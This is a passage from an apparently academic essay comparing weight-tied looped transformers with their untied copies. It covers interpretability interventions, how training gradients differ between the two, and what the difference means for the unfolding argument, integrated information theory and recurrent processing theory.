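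Whether a change must be maintained across loops depends on the concept. For countries, making the exchange in a single loop worked nearly as well as making it in all three. It switched 31 of 48 answers in loop 2 alone and 30 in loop 4 alone, compared with 33 in all three together. Almost all of the difference between the single-loop and three-loop exchanges came from months and animals. For months, the exchange switched 16 answers when made in all three loops but none when made in loop 2 alone. For numbers, it switched no answers in any condition.

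Later loops can also repair only some damage. They fully compensated for the loss of one direction in loop 2, but when Wang and Reid removed ten directions there, only 6 of 42 answers stayed correct. Removing ten random directions in all three loops left 37 correct, so the damage depended on which directions were removed.

In Huginn, changing only the last window had the same effect as changing all three, while changing only the window before it had almost no effect. An edit therefore has to come within about two iterations of the end to affect the answer. The switching rate was low partly because Huginn answered only 44% of the questions correctly without any intervention.

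Huginn loses these edits because it keeps rebuilding its state from the original input, which the core receives at every iteration. Wang and Reid replaced that input partway through a run with the input from a prompt that differed by one word. The final answer switched to fit the new prompt in all 30 tests, even when the replacement began at iteration 12. The old answer faded within about two iterations. When they reduced the input to a quarter of its strength for only the last four iterations, the model's next word changed on all eight prompts tested. This dependence on the input may also help explain why compressed Huginn recovered once its original weights were restored.

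A weight-tied loop does not necessarily undo changes to a single iteration. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, studied a smaller loop that follows a chain of ten memorised relations in six iterations. Before one iteration, they replaced the part of the activation at a single position that identified the entity the model had reached. Depending on the iteration, between 79% and 99% of final answers followed from the replacement.

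### The copy's results would be identical

An untied copy of Ouro, with 192 stored layers, has the same activations as the loop on every prompt. By the chain rule, the Jacobian between two layers is the product of the Jacobians of the steps between them. Each step's Jacobian depends only on the weight values at that step and the activations that enter it. These are the same in both networks, so the Jacobians between layers, their averages and the word directions are also the same.

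An experimenter would therefore make the same edits to both networks, and the remaining layers would respond identically. The copy of Ouro would switch 38% of its answers if the experimenter changed its last three blocks of 48 layers, and 21% if they changed only the second. In a copy of Huginn, the similarity between iterations would also be 0.9991, falling to 0.43 after misalignment.

The repeating Jacobians are therefore evidence that the iterations have equal weights, but not that they use a single stored set of weights. The Jacobians fit a description of the copy as one programme run four times or as four identical programmes run once each. Wang and Reid's method depends on this equivalence, since their adapter presents the loop to the fitting software as a deep stack with fixed weights. None of their experiments changes a weight, so none tests the interventions on which a loop and its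 copy differ.

### Different computations from the same weights

Iterations of a loop can do different things even though they share the same weights. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained small looped models to follow links in a graph and name the node eight links away. One model ran a two-layer block eight times, enough to follow one link per loop. But its predictions, read out after each loop, mostly advanced one node at a time in some runs and two in others. Once a run had reached the answer, further loops didn't change it.

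Wu and colleagues also tested whether the state that enters a loop determines which computation the loop performs. They took a model with six loops, froze its weights and let it find the answer to a question. They then passed the state through a small added layer and ran the block once more. With one version of the layer, the model moved to the next node in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without the layer. With another version, it moved ahead two nodes in 98.2% of cases. The added layer processed each position in the text separately, so only the frozen block could look up the links.

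Much of this choice depended on attention. An attention pattern specifies which positions in the text each position takes information from. When Wu and colleagues copied the patterns from two-node runs into one-node runs and left the rest of the content in place, the share of two-node answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying the patterns from one-node runs into two-node runs raised the share of one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%.

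Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in a lightly fine-tuned Ouro, which had to track a letter as it changed hands eight times. The model answered none of 256 questions correctly without added layers, and 251 with layers added before loops 2 to 4. It answered 248 correctly without the added layers when the researchers copied in only the attention patterns of 16 selected components from the runs that had them.

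The control weakened when Wu and colleagues reused the added layers in successive loops, with accuracy falling to 56.3% for one-node steps and 23.6% for two-node steps by the third loop.

These results weaken the inference that a model with one set of weights runs one process. A single rule can do different things to different inputs. For example, the rule x → max(0, x − 1) turns 2 into 1 and 1 into 0, but leaves 0 unchanged. One could call this one process, defined by the rule, or two processes, counting down and staying at 0. Similarly, the looped models apply one function throughout, but at the level of the task they sometimes advance one node, sometimes two and sometimes none.

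We can't tell how many processes an untied copy has by counting its weight stores either. An untied copy of Wu and colleagues' model would have a separate store for each block, but it would advance and stop in exactly the same places as the original.

A single set of weights could contain two mechanisms by Woodward's test of whether each can be changed separately. If moving one node and moving two rely on partly different weights, damaging some of those weights might disable one computation and leave the other intact. Wu and colleagues' patches show that attention helps select the computation, but not whether an engineer could disable one without the other.

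### What separately trained networks can show

Massoli and colleagues also compared looped models with untied networks that they trained from scratch. The looped models ran an 11-layer block four or eight times, while the untied networks had 44 or 88 layers. The researchers trained the models to memorise invented biographies of up to 100,000 people. They then fitted a decoder after each loop or layer and measured how well it could predict facts such as a person's employer.

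The looped models reached half of their final score between 23% and 65% of the way through the run, depending on the number of people and loops. Untied networks of the same width reached it between 81% and 88% of the way through. This is a large difference, but an untied copy of a looped model would have the same timing as the original.

The timing also changed greatly while the weights stayed tied. Massoli and colleagues trained eight other looped models to give the answer after every loop, with a separate output adjustment for each loop. In all eight, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop.

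Training also mattered when Sesodia and colleagues compared a loop with an untied 32-layer network. Only the loop started training with some of its weights at zero. When they also scored the untied network's predictions at three intermediate layers, it solved the task in two of five runs. In those runs it found the intermediate nodes gradually, much as the loop did.

Wang and Reid's comparison with Qwen3.6-27B involves even more differences. They acknowledge that, with only one trained model of each kind, they could not separate the effects of architecture, training and size. The results also do not always split between tied and untied models. When they added an unrelated concept to the activations and asked the model what it was thinking of, Ouro's top answer was that concept 31% of the time. Neither Huginn nor Qwen3.6-27B ever gave it as the top answer.

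Weight tying can affect how a network responds to activation interventions only by changing the weights it learns. Comparing separately trained tied and untied networks can reveal that effect if their training is otherwise the same.

A loop and its unrolled copy respond differently to weight interventions because they store their weights differently, so only the size of the difference needs measuring. It can't be measured using a separately trained network, whose layers may do different work from the loop's iterations. For example, iteration 5 of Sesodia and colleagues' loop matches layers 17 to 20 of their untied network in depth, but the answer became readable at different depths in the two networks. Damaging those layers would show how much the untied network relies on them, but not how the loop would behave if someone could change iteration 5 alone.

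## One training step applied to a loop and to its untied copy

Training changes a network's stored weights many thousands of times, and a loop and its untied copy respond differently to such changes. A training step is not an intervention in Woodward's strict sense, because the size of the change depends on the activations in the preceding run. But it does show what happens when training uses the same error to correct one shared weight or several separate ones.

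### One term per iteration

A training program computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from a target. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. In the simplest method, gradient descent, the program multiplies each gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from its weight.

In a loop with the rule h_t = f(h_(t−1); w), the weight affects h_t directly, through the calculation at iteration t, and indirectly, through h_(t−1), which already depends on it. The chain rule adds the two effects:

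dh_t/dw = ∂h_t/∂w + (∂h_t/∂h_(t−1)) · dh_(t−1)/dw

Here ∂h_t/∂w is the effect of changing the weight at iteration t alone, with h_(t−1) held constant. The last factor expands in the same way, and so on back to h_0, which does not depend on w. With L for the loss, this leaves one term per iteration:

dL/dw = Σ_t (dL/dh_t) · (∂h_t/∂w)

In the untied copy, w_t enters only the calculation at iteration t, so its gradient is a single term:

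dL/dw_t = (dL/dh_t) · (∂h_t/∂w_t)

To train the loop, the program computes how a tiny weight change at each iteration separately would affect the loss, adds these effects, and uses the total to update the one shared weight. As long as the copy's weights are all equal, these effects are the same as the copy's separate gradients.

### The same error, two different corrections

The three-step example starts at 4 and, with every weight at 0.5, gives 3, 2.5 and 2.25. Suppose the target is 2 and the loss is ½(x_3 − 2)². The terms of dx_3/dw are:

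- iteration 1: 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1
- iteration 2: 3 × 0.5 = 1.5
- iteration 3: 2.5

The output is 0.25 too high, so the copy's gradients are 0.25 times these terms, or 0.25, 0.375 and 0.625. The loop's gradient is their sum, 1.25. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 has these results:

| Network | Weights | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, before the step | 0.5 throughout | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
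| Copy, after the step | 0.475, 0.4625, 0.4375 | 2.9 | 2.341 | 2.024 |
| Loop, after the step | 0.375 throughout | 2.5 | 1.938 | 1.727 |
| Loop, with a third of the learning rate | 0.458 throughout | 2.833 | 2.299 | 2.054 |

The copy almost reaches the target. The loop overshoots it and ends up slightly further away than it began.

The loop's bigger step explains only part of the gap between the outputs. With a third of the learning rate, the loop's weight falls to 0.458, the average of the copy's three new weights, but the outputs still differ because the copy made its largest cut at iteration 3, where a cut lowers the output most. A learning rate of about 0.0387 would bring the loop's output to 2.024, the same as the copy's, but x_1 would be 2.81 in the loop and 2.9 in the copy. From a starting value of 0, the loop would output 1.656 and the copy 1.640. No learning rate can make the two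 networks identical, because the copy now has three different weights and the loop has only one.

The networks now also respond differently to activation interventions. Setting x_2 to 5 gave 3.5 in both before the step. After the step with a learning rate of 0.1, it gives 2.875 in the loop and about 3.19 in the copy.

Whether an untied copy keeps matching its loop depends on the training rule as well as on storage. *Speeding up Deep Model Training by Sharing Weights and Then Unsharing* (2021) describes a program that starts a network's layers with equal weights and updates each layer by the average of their gradients. The weights stay equal, as if the layers shared a single store. If the program summed the gradients instead of averaging them, an untied copy would match its loop after every such update. At a chosen point in training, the program starts updating each layer by its own gradient,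 and the weights can then separate.

### Every iteration contributes and every iteration uses the result

We can trace the loop's larger correction to pairs of iterations. In the table below, each row is an iteration that contributes to the weight change, and each column is an iteration that then uses the changed weight. Each entry is a linear estimate of how much that pair lowers the output.

| Contributed by | Used at iteration 1 | Used at iteration 2 | Used at iteration 3 |
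|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.0625 |
| Iteration 2 | 0.0375 | 0.05625 | 0.09375 |
| Iteration 3 | 0.0625 | 0.09375 | 0.15625 |

All nine entries, which add up to 0.625, apply to the loop. Only the diagonal entries, which add up to 0.2375, apply to the copy, because the correction computed for iteration 1 goes into w_1, which only iteration 1 uses. The actual falls were 0.523 for the loop and 0.226 for the copy, a little smaller than these sums because the weights' effects shrink as the weights fall.

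*DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same effect in language models that apply each stored layer R times. If the R contributions to a layer's gradient point in the same direction and have the same size, the tied update is R times as large as each separate update would be, and all R applications use it. The first-order change in the loop's output is then the sum of R² equal entries, compared with R for the copy, so it is R times as large. In the small example the ratio is 25 to 9.5, or about 2.6 rather than 3, because the three terms have the same sign but different sizes.

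Contributions can also cancel. If one iteration contributes +2 and another −2, the tied weight does not move, but both of the copy's weights do. Li and colleagues therefore use an alignment coefficient, κ, which ranges from 0 to R. When contributions are unrelated, κ stays roughly constant as R grows, and the loop behaves much like an ordinary deep network.

Li and colleagues designed DeepLoop for the worst case, κ = R, but did not measure how well real contributions align. An earlier method for deep networks, DeepNorm, strengthens the path that carries a layer's input past the layer and shrinks the layer's initial weights, both by amounts that depend on the fourth root of the depth. DeepLoop uses the square root instead. In models based on GPT-2 small, this made almost no difference without looping, but lowered the loss by 0.016 with three loops and 0.023 with five. These were single training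 runs, and the comparison models also arranged their normalisation differently, so the gains may not all come from the new scaling.

In *Loop-μP*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated a 12-layer stack up to 64 times and measured how far a single training step moved the final activations. The movement grew with the number of loops unless they divided each layer's contribution by that number. They attribute the growth to the same update entering every pass, so that its effects add up.

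Their result supports only half of the DeepLoop account, because they used AdamW, a version of the training method Adam. Adam divides each gradient by a running measure of its size, so adding up R contributions doesn't make the update R times larger. In the three-step example, Adam's first step moves every weight by the full learning rate in the direction that lowers the loss. With a rate of 0.1, the loop's weight and all three of the copy's weights fall to 0.4, so the networks still match. They differ after the second step, which, with Adam's usual settings, moves the loop's weight to 0.377 and the copy's weights to 0.371, 0.374 and 0.381.

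An iteration of the loop can also be changed by an update it didn't contribute to. To save computation, many engineers truncate the gradient, keeping only the terms from the last few iterations, as Geiping and colleagues did for Huginn. If we keep only the last term in the example, the loop's weight falls to 0.4375 at all three iterations and the output is 1.964. In the copy, the same update changes only w_3, and the output is 2.094.

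Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested truncation in nearly 600 training runs in *Truncate or Not?*. Training a model with two loops and keeping both terms takes about as much computation per word as training one with four loops and keeping one term. They trained their ten main loop settings at 24 combinations of model size and training length, and the two-loop model had the lower loss in all 24.

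### Splitting influence by iteration

Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, use the separate terms to find out which steps of a loop's computation a training example affects. They start from TracIn, which estimates how much training on one example lowers the loss on another. At several saved points in training, TracIn takes the dot product of the two examples' gradients and weights it by the learning rate. A positive score means the training example helped.

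For a loop, Kaissis and colleagues replace the test example's gradient with its term for a single iteration. If z is the training example, z′ the test example and I_t the influence at iteration t, then

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ_t I_t(z, z′).

They call this a conservation identity because the parts add up exactly to the original score, which follows from the gradient being a sum. The split can reveal effects that cancel out in the total, such as an example that helps at early iterations and does equal harm at later ones.

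They also split the influence more finely, by pairs of iterations, one from the training run and one from the test run, as in the nine-entry table above. An untied copy with the same weights would have only the diagonal of that table, so the off-diagonal entries measure influence that exists because the weights are tied.

Kaissis and colleagues added loops to Nanochat, a chat model with 328 million parameters, and trained it using gradients from the last four loops. They then measured how much GSM8K training problems influenced test problems when the model ran between 2 and 16 loops, using the gradient terms from every loop. Influence grew by a roughly constant factor from one loop to the next, and the last loop usually accounted for at least half of the total. This pattern held however many loops the model ran, so they suggest that the model keeps an internal count of its loops.

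A loop can produce this pattern without counting. Suppose x → 0.5x + 1 has settled at 2. From the last iteration backwards, the terms are then 2, 1, 0.5, and so on. Over many iterations, the last term makes up just over half of the total because the effects of earlier changes fade. If Nanochat's loop also shrinks the effects of earlier changes, we should expect the measurements even without a counter.

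An engineer who finds the iteration at which a weight matters most still cannot change the weight at that iteration alone. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used gradients to select weights that mattered at particular iterations, then altered those weights. The damage was no greater at the selected iterations than at others, and it built up over successive iterations.

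### From one weight group to twelve

Zhang and colleagues also compared degrees of tying in networks with an effective depth of 12, dividing the layers among 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 weight groups used in rotation. One group gives a fully tied loop, and twelve give an untied network. With three groups, for example, layers 1, 4, 7 and 10 share weights, and the gradient for those weights is the sum of four terms, one from each layer.

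In one task, the networks had to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects and give the running result at every position. The rearrangements came from A5, the group of 60 that can be made with an even number of swaps. The table shows the average share of positions the networks got right in sequences of length 64.

| Weight groups | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
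| Total parameters matched | 10% | 15% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Layer width constant | 10% | 23% | 17% | 25% | 23% | 15% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reusing weights is necessary for learning the task, because every setting with three or more groups failed to learn it when they matched the total number of parameters. Matching the totals required narrower layers in the networks with more groups. When all the layers had the same width, every partly or fully untied setting beat the loop. The failures could therefore come from the narrow layers rather than from separate updates.

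The number of runs is also small. Zhang and colleagues report nine failures in nine runs, although four settings with three runs each would make twelve. In their other experiments, a fully tied loop learned A5 from scratch in only 8 of 22 runs, so three runs are weak evidence about any one setting. Failure in every run with three or more groups is harder to attribute to chance.

On ordinary text, Xiong and colleagues found a much smaller difference. They compared models that ran a block twice with untied models that had a separate block for each pass. Across four sizes, the untied models' loss after training was 0.009 to 0.017 lower, on losses of roughly 2.3 to 2.8. The untied models had about 1.5 times as many parameters, not counting those that convert words to and from numbers. Looped models with wider layers and about 80% of the untied models' parameters had a lower loss than the untied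 models, but used more computation.

Both experiments compare the results of long training runs, in which small differences between updates can build up or cancel out. Neither takes a trained loop and its exact copy and tracks both through further training.

### Learning systems and frozen ones

Most language models have frozen weights while people use them. For a frozen loop and its untied copy, the difference in their weight profiles concerns only what would happen if someone edited a weight, and no ordinary run depends on such an edit. If each network learns as it runs and each weight gets its own gradient, the difference affects later runs, because the same input and error leave the two networks with different weights.

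Learning also weakens the argument for leaving weights out of the causal model. We can treat weights as constants in the laws that link activations when the network is frozen. But when it learns, one run changes the weights and the new weights affect the next run, so a model that covers several runs has to include how they change.

With a training step between two runs, the loop and its untied copy are learning systems with different causal structures, even in a model whose only variables are the activations of both runs. Suppose an experimenter sets x_2 to 2 during the first run. Both networks then output exactly 2, so the loss is zero, no weight changes, and both output 2.25 on the next run. Without the intervention, the next outputs would have been 1.727 in the loop and 2.024 in the copy. The same intervention therefore raises the loop's next output by 0.523 and the copy's by 0.226.

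In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025) argues that a theory of consciousness should be falsifiable and non-trivial, and that theories requiring continual learning can meet this standard. He links language models' lack of continual learning to their lack of consciousness. This would be a reason to treat learning networks differently from frozen ones, but not to treat a loop differently from its untied copy when both learn.

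One can also reply that how a system would learn has no bearing on its present mental state. The loop and the copy have identical activations during the first run. The update comes afterwards, and it is hard to see how it could affect what the system was experiencing earlier. People with severe amnesia form few lasting memories of new events, yet they are clearly conscious. The comparison isn't exact, since many of them can still learn new skills.

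The reply is strongest if a mental state fits within a single run. A language model performs one run for each word or part of a word it produces. If it updated its weights after each run, a thought that lasted a whole sentence would span many updates, and the loop and the copy would go through different activations during the thought. A defender of the reply can accept this and say that the mental difference comes from those activations, and that the arrangement of the weight stores matters only because it helped produce them.

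For this reason, learning systems are a poor test of whether causal structure matters in itself, because once the outputs and activations differ, theories that ignore weight storage can also treat the two systems differently. A better test would use an untied copy that learns by adding up all its gradients and applying the total to every weight. Its outputs, activations and weight values would match the loop's throughout training, and only an edit to one of its stores would reveal the difference. Learning therefore doesn't guarantee that the difference between tied and untied weights will ever affect a system's behavior. The philosopher Tim Maudlin's imaginary machine Olympia raises the question of whether a difference that never shows up could matter to a mind.

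## The unfolding argument and theories of consciousness

Some theories of consciousness require feedback among a system's parts. Unrolling a loop into a row of separate circuits removes the feedback but preserves the outputs. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to object to causal structure theories in general.

One of their two main examples is recurrent processing theory (RPT), which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme proposed. When we see something, signals first sweep from lower to higher visual areas of the brain. According to RPT, this sweep is unconscious, and experience begins when the higher areas send signals back to the lower ones. In experiments that supporters cite, activity in the visual cortex rose after about 100 milliseconds when subjects consciously saw a figure. This rise did not occur when another image masked the figure or when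 the subjects were under anaesthesia.

The other example is integrated information theory (IIT), which gives each system a number, φ, measuring how far its parts form a whole that can't be divided without losing something. According to IIT, a system is conscious if its φ is above zero. In a feedforward system, where signals only travel forward, φ is always zero.

### Four premises and a dilemma

The argument has four premises:

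1. Science relies on physical measurements, and measurements of consciousness rest on subjective reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures brain activity or other internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain's role in consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

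Suppose a person's reports seem to support a causal structure theory. Premise 2 implies that a feedforward system could give the same reports. If supporters accept that this system is conscious, their theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment could show that they are right, so Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is outside science.

In one thought experiment, a surgeon replaces the brain's recurrent sound-processing areas with a feedforward implant that receives and sends the same nerve signals. The patient still describes the sound of rain in the same words, and every hearing experiment gives the same result as before.

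The substitution also works in the other direction. An engineer can insert a recurrent device with a high φ into a feedforward network, then add layers that undo the device's effect on the signal. The outputs stay the same, but φ can be as high as the engineer likes. According to IIT, a network with the right device would experience the smell of ham while reporting that it sees a cat.

Doerig and colleagues accept that φ may be higher when people are awake than when they are asleep. They think this is because recurrent networks usually need fewer neurons than feedforward ones, and a brain has to fit inside a skull. Engineers tie weights for a similar reason, to save memory.

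Premise 2 rests on theorems that both kinds of network can approximate any input-output function arbitrarily closely. Usher, in *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness*, replies that the equivalence may hold only for static functions, and not for a network's patterns over time or its reactions. This criticism doesn't apply to an untied copy with a fixed number of iterations, because the copy goes through the same activations as its loop in the same order. *Time consciousness* points out that unfolding adds layers in space and changes how a system gets from input to output without changing when it does so.

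Premise 2 fails for some systems that learn. *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* (O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger, 2025) proves that a static feedforward network isn't equivalent to a recurrent network whose weights change as it runs. But an untied copy can also learn, and if it applies the loop's total gradient to each of its stores, it keeps matching the loop. The proof therefore distinguishes learning networks from frozen ones, but doesn't establish a difference between tied and untied weights.

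### Counting a weight change as an input

Doerig and colleagues also consider experiments that act directly on the brain. They treat stimulation from an electrode, or from a magnetic coil through the skull, as part of the input. The same approach works for activation interventions on a loop and its untied copy. If we count setting x_2 in the three-step example as an input, the networks still have the same input-output function, because they respond to it in the same way.

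Now suppose that writing a number to a memory address also counts as an input. The loop then has two inputs, the starting value and the weight, and its output is

x_3 = x_0·w³ + w² + w + 1.

The copy's four inputs are the starting value and three weights. Setting one stored weight to 0.6 raises the loop's output more than the copy's. The networks then no longer have the same input-output function, so premise 3 does not apply to them.

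This doesn't rescue causal structure theories, because premise 2 applies to the new function too. A feedforward network can compute x_0·w³ + w² + w + 1 if a single input line carries w to all three layers. It would respond to every weight change exactly as the loop does, without any feedback. Counting weight changes as inputs therefore distinguishes a machine with one weight store from a machine with three, but not a loop from a row of layers.

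Experiments on consciousness already include interventions that resemble changing a network's weights. Anaesthetics alter how neurons respond to the signals they receive, which is more like changing a weight than like sending a signal through an electrode. If results under anaesthesia are evidence about RPT, then the dose is one of the inputs, and there is no obvious reason to exclude changes to a stored weight. This is a reply to the objection that the weights determine which function a network computes, so changing them replaces the system instead of giving it a new input.

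Premises 3 and 4 do not rule out counting weight changes as inputs. The experimenter edits a weight and then reads only the output. Finding the weight's address requires some knowledge of the machine's internals, as does placing an electrode.

Drawing a conclusion about consciousness from the different responses is harder. The loop and the copy give identical reports before the edit. After it, they compute different functions, so their reports may differ whichever theory is true. Anyone who concludes that the unedited networks had different experiences has assumed that the number of weight stores is relevant to consciousness. Premise 4 rules out that kind of assumption about brain activity, and the same reasoning applies to weight stores.

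### Replies about measurement

Critics have attacked premise 4 in particular, and the argument fails without it. Together, the four premises would count against almost every theory of consciousness, not just causal structure theories.

Dropping premise 4 helps theories about feedback more than it would help a theory about weight stores. If a loop and its unrolled copy each run on dedicated circuits, recordings would show whether one set of circuits is active three times or three sets are active once each. But recordings of activity can't show how many stores hold the weights, because the activations are the same either way and frozen weights don't change. To find out, researchers would have to inspect or edit the memory.

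Hoel and Johannes Kleiner generalised the unfolding argument. They distinguish what a theory predicts about a system's experience from what scientists infer from the system's reports and behaviour. If swapping in another system can change the predictions but not the inferences, the two no longer match and the theory fails. If the predictions and inferences can never differ, the theory is trivial. Hoel argues that theories about algorithms have the same problem, because the shortest program that computes a function could replace any other program that computes it.

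Replacing a loop with its untied copy is a very small substitution that leaves scientists' inferences about experience unchanged, as long as they rely only on reports from unedited systems. Under that condition, a theory that predicted different experiences for the two systems would conflict with the inference for at least one of them. If scientists also used reports made after weight edits, the substitution could change their inferences.

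Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, designed two simple electronic controllers for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after receiving eight quarters. The controllers need eight internal states, so each has three bits of memory. In the first, the bits influence one another through feedback, and integrated information is above zero. For the second, they chose binary codes for the eight states that let information flow between the bits in only one direction, which makes integrated information zero.

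The two controllers go through corresponding states and operate the barrier the same way. If scientists infer experience from the eight abstract states and the transitions between them, IIT is already false, because it treats the controllers differently. If they infer it from the binary codes, IIT becomes unfalsifiable, because its predictions depend on the same codes.

Hanson and Walker point out that changes below the level of the codes, such as building the same rules from another kind of logic gate, make no difference to IIT. Storing a weight three times instead of once seems to be a similar change, provided the stores do not count as parts of the system.

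In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply to critics who appeal directly to experience. They argue that scientists can measure experience only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them. On their view, IIT separates consciousness from everything measurable and leaves it with no causal power. We could then not trust reports about experience, even though IIT's own axioms depend on those reports. A theory that gave an unedited loop and its copy different experiences would have the same problem, since the difference could never affect what either network reported.

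### Separating the units from the weight stores

When an engineer unrolls a loop onto dedicated hardware, two things change together. Each step gets its own physical units and its own weight store. But an engineer could also change only one of these. For the three-step example, there are four possible machines:

- **One block, one store:** a single block of circuitry feeds its output back into its input and always reads the same weight. This is the loop.
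- **One block, three stores:** the same block runs three times, but a step counter makes it read a different store each time.
- **Three blocks, one store:** the signal passes through three blocks in a row, which all read the same weight.
- **Three blocks, three stores:** each block in the row has its own weight. This is the untied copy.

All four output 2.25 without intervention. The table shows their outputs under each of two interventions: writing 0.6 to one store before the run, and holding the output of one physical block at 5 for the whole run.

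| Machine | One store set to 0.6 | One block held at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One block, one store | 2.824 | 5 |
| One block, three stores | 2.35, 2.4 or 2.5 | 5 |
| Three blocks, one store | 2.824 | 2.75, 3.5 or 5 |
| Three blocks, three stores | 2.35, 2.4 or 2.5 | 2.75, 3.5 or 5 |

The result of the weight change depends only on the number of stores, and the result of the clamp depends only on the number of blocks.

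In a brain, it would be difficult to change feedback without also changing weight sharing, because a synapse both connects two neurons and stores the strength of the connection. When activity goes around a feedback circuit again, it passes through the same neurons and synapses. This may be why theories from neuroscience include long discussions of feedback but little about shared weights.

Kanai and Ma (2026) compare a recurrent system with its unrolled version in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. Their example has two bits, x and y, and an input bit u. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of u and the old x is 1, and 0 otherwise. The recurrent machine stores x and y in two registers and overwrites them at each step. The unrolled machine has separate nodes for each step (x_0, y_0, x_1, y_1 and so on).

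If both bits start at 1 and every input is 0, both bits stay at 1. In the recurrent machine, holding the y register at 0 from step 1 makes x equal to 0 at steps 2, 3 and 4. In the unrolled machine, setting only the node y_1 to 0 makes x equal to 0, 1 and 0 at those steps. To match the recurrent machine, an experimenter has to set y_1, y_2 and y_3 all to 0. Kanai and Ma conclude that the machines have different causal organisations even though their outputs match when nobody intervenes.

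This conclusion depends on counting the long clamp as one intervention and the three settings as three. If we list every intervention as a setting of a bit at a particular step, the two machines match. The example also has no adjustable weights, so it shows the effect of changing the number of physical units, not the number of weight stores.

*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* goes further and claims that unrolled systems tend to diverge from recurrent ones when someone intervenes on them. But an exact untied copy does not diverge from the recurrent system when someone makes the same momentary change to an activation in both.

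### Integrated information with frozen and changing weights

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, describe a system by its transition probability matrix, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every current state of the system's units. They interpret these probabilities as interventional, meaning that someone sets all the units to a chosen state and lets the system take one step. IIT therefore applies Pearl's do-operation to the states of units but leaves the rule that links one state to the next unchanged.

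Feedback matters in IIT because the theory scores a system's unity by the cut that makes the least difference. Suppose units A and B each copy the other's previous state. Cutting either connection makes it impossible to predict one unit's next state from the other, so the pair forms a whole. If A sends signals to B but B sends none back, a cut in the direction from B to A changes nothing, so the pair scores zero.

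A row of blocks also has a φ of zero, whether or not the blocks share a weight store. In the one-block machines, φ can be above zero, because a realistic block would have many units that affect one another from one pass to the next. Reusing hardware does not guarantee such feedback. Both of Hanson and Walker's controllers use the same three bits for every coin, but only one has feedback between the bits.

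Supporters of IIT accept that systems with the same function can have different experiences. An earlier version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three coin-counting systems that do the same job and have equivalent overall dynamics, but IIT assigns them different cause-effect structures.

The weights affect this analysis only through the transition matrix. Changing a weight's value changes the matrix and may change φ. But if three stores hold the same value, the matrix for the block's units is the same as with one store.

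If the stores hold different values, the rule changes from step to step, and no single matrix for the block's units covers the whole run. An analyst can recover a single matrix by adding the weight stores and the step counter to the description. IIT treats everything outside the candidate system as background and takes the background's current state as given, so an analyst can also treat each step separately, using the weight that applies at that step.

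This assumes that the stores and the counter are outside the conscious system. With frozen weights, IIT's own rules support the assumption. The stores affect the block's activity, but the activity doesn't affect the stores, so any system that included both would have a one-way connection between them and score zero.

If the machine learns while it runs, its activity can change the stores, which then affect later activity. Under IIT, the stores could then be part of the conscious system. A machine with one store and a machine with three would have different units and different matrices, so under IIT they could have different experiences even if the three stores always held equal values. But an IIT analysis uses only the timescale at which integration is highest, and the weights might change too slowly to count at that scale.

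All of this assumes that each network runs on dedicated hardware. IIT's supporters analyse an ordinary computer by its physical elements, not by the network it is running. As Kanai and Ma report, Findlay and colleagues argued in 2024 that a computer can simulate another system perfectly without having the same cause-effect structure. If so, a loop running on an ordinary processor doesn't have the φ of the network in its diagram, and neither does its unrolled copy. Kanai and Ma object that treating the hardware elements as the units is itself an outside observer's choice.

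### Feedback as wiring or as an algorithm

RPT has a physical and an algorithmic reading. On the physical reading, consciousness needs physical parts that send signals back to one another. The two one-block machines could then meet RPT's condition if their blocks had lower and higher stages like those of the visual system. The two three-block machines could not. The number of weight stores would make no difference.

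On the algorithmic reading, RPT requires later results to feed into a repeat of earlier processing, but different hardware can do the repeating. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that this reading makes RPT compatible with computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness. All four machines do the same repeated computation, so on this reading RPT would have to treat them alike.

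*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories by the level of description on which consciousness depends, according to each theory. The five levels are behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the organism, and the organism together with its environment. The algorithmic reading fits the level of computation, and the physical reading fits the level of internal causal structure.

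Chandaria and colleagues call RPT a computational theory, but they count the "causal topology" of the processing as part of the computation and infer that purely feedforward networks would be unconscious. The untied copy is hard to place on this account because its signals only travel forward, but it does the same computation as the loop.

The algorithmic reading also needs a way to tell when a later layer repeats the work of an earlier one. The obvious test is whether both layers compute the same function, which they do if they have equal weights. Ouro, which loops its whole stack of layers, would meet this test, and so would its untied copy, but an ordinary language model, whose layers have different weights, would not. Changing one weight in the untied copy would make one pass through the stack slightly different from the others, and RPT does not specify how similar the passes have to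 be. So the algorithmic reading may be sensitive to whether the weights are equal, but not to whether they are stored once or as separate copies.

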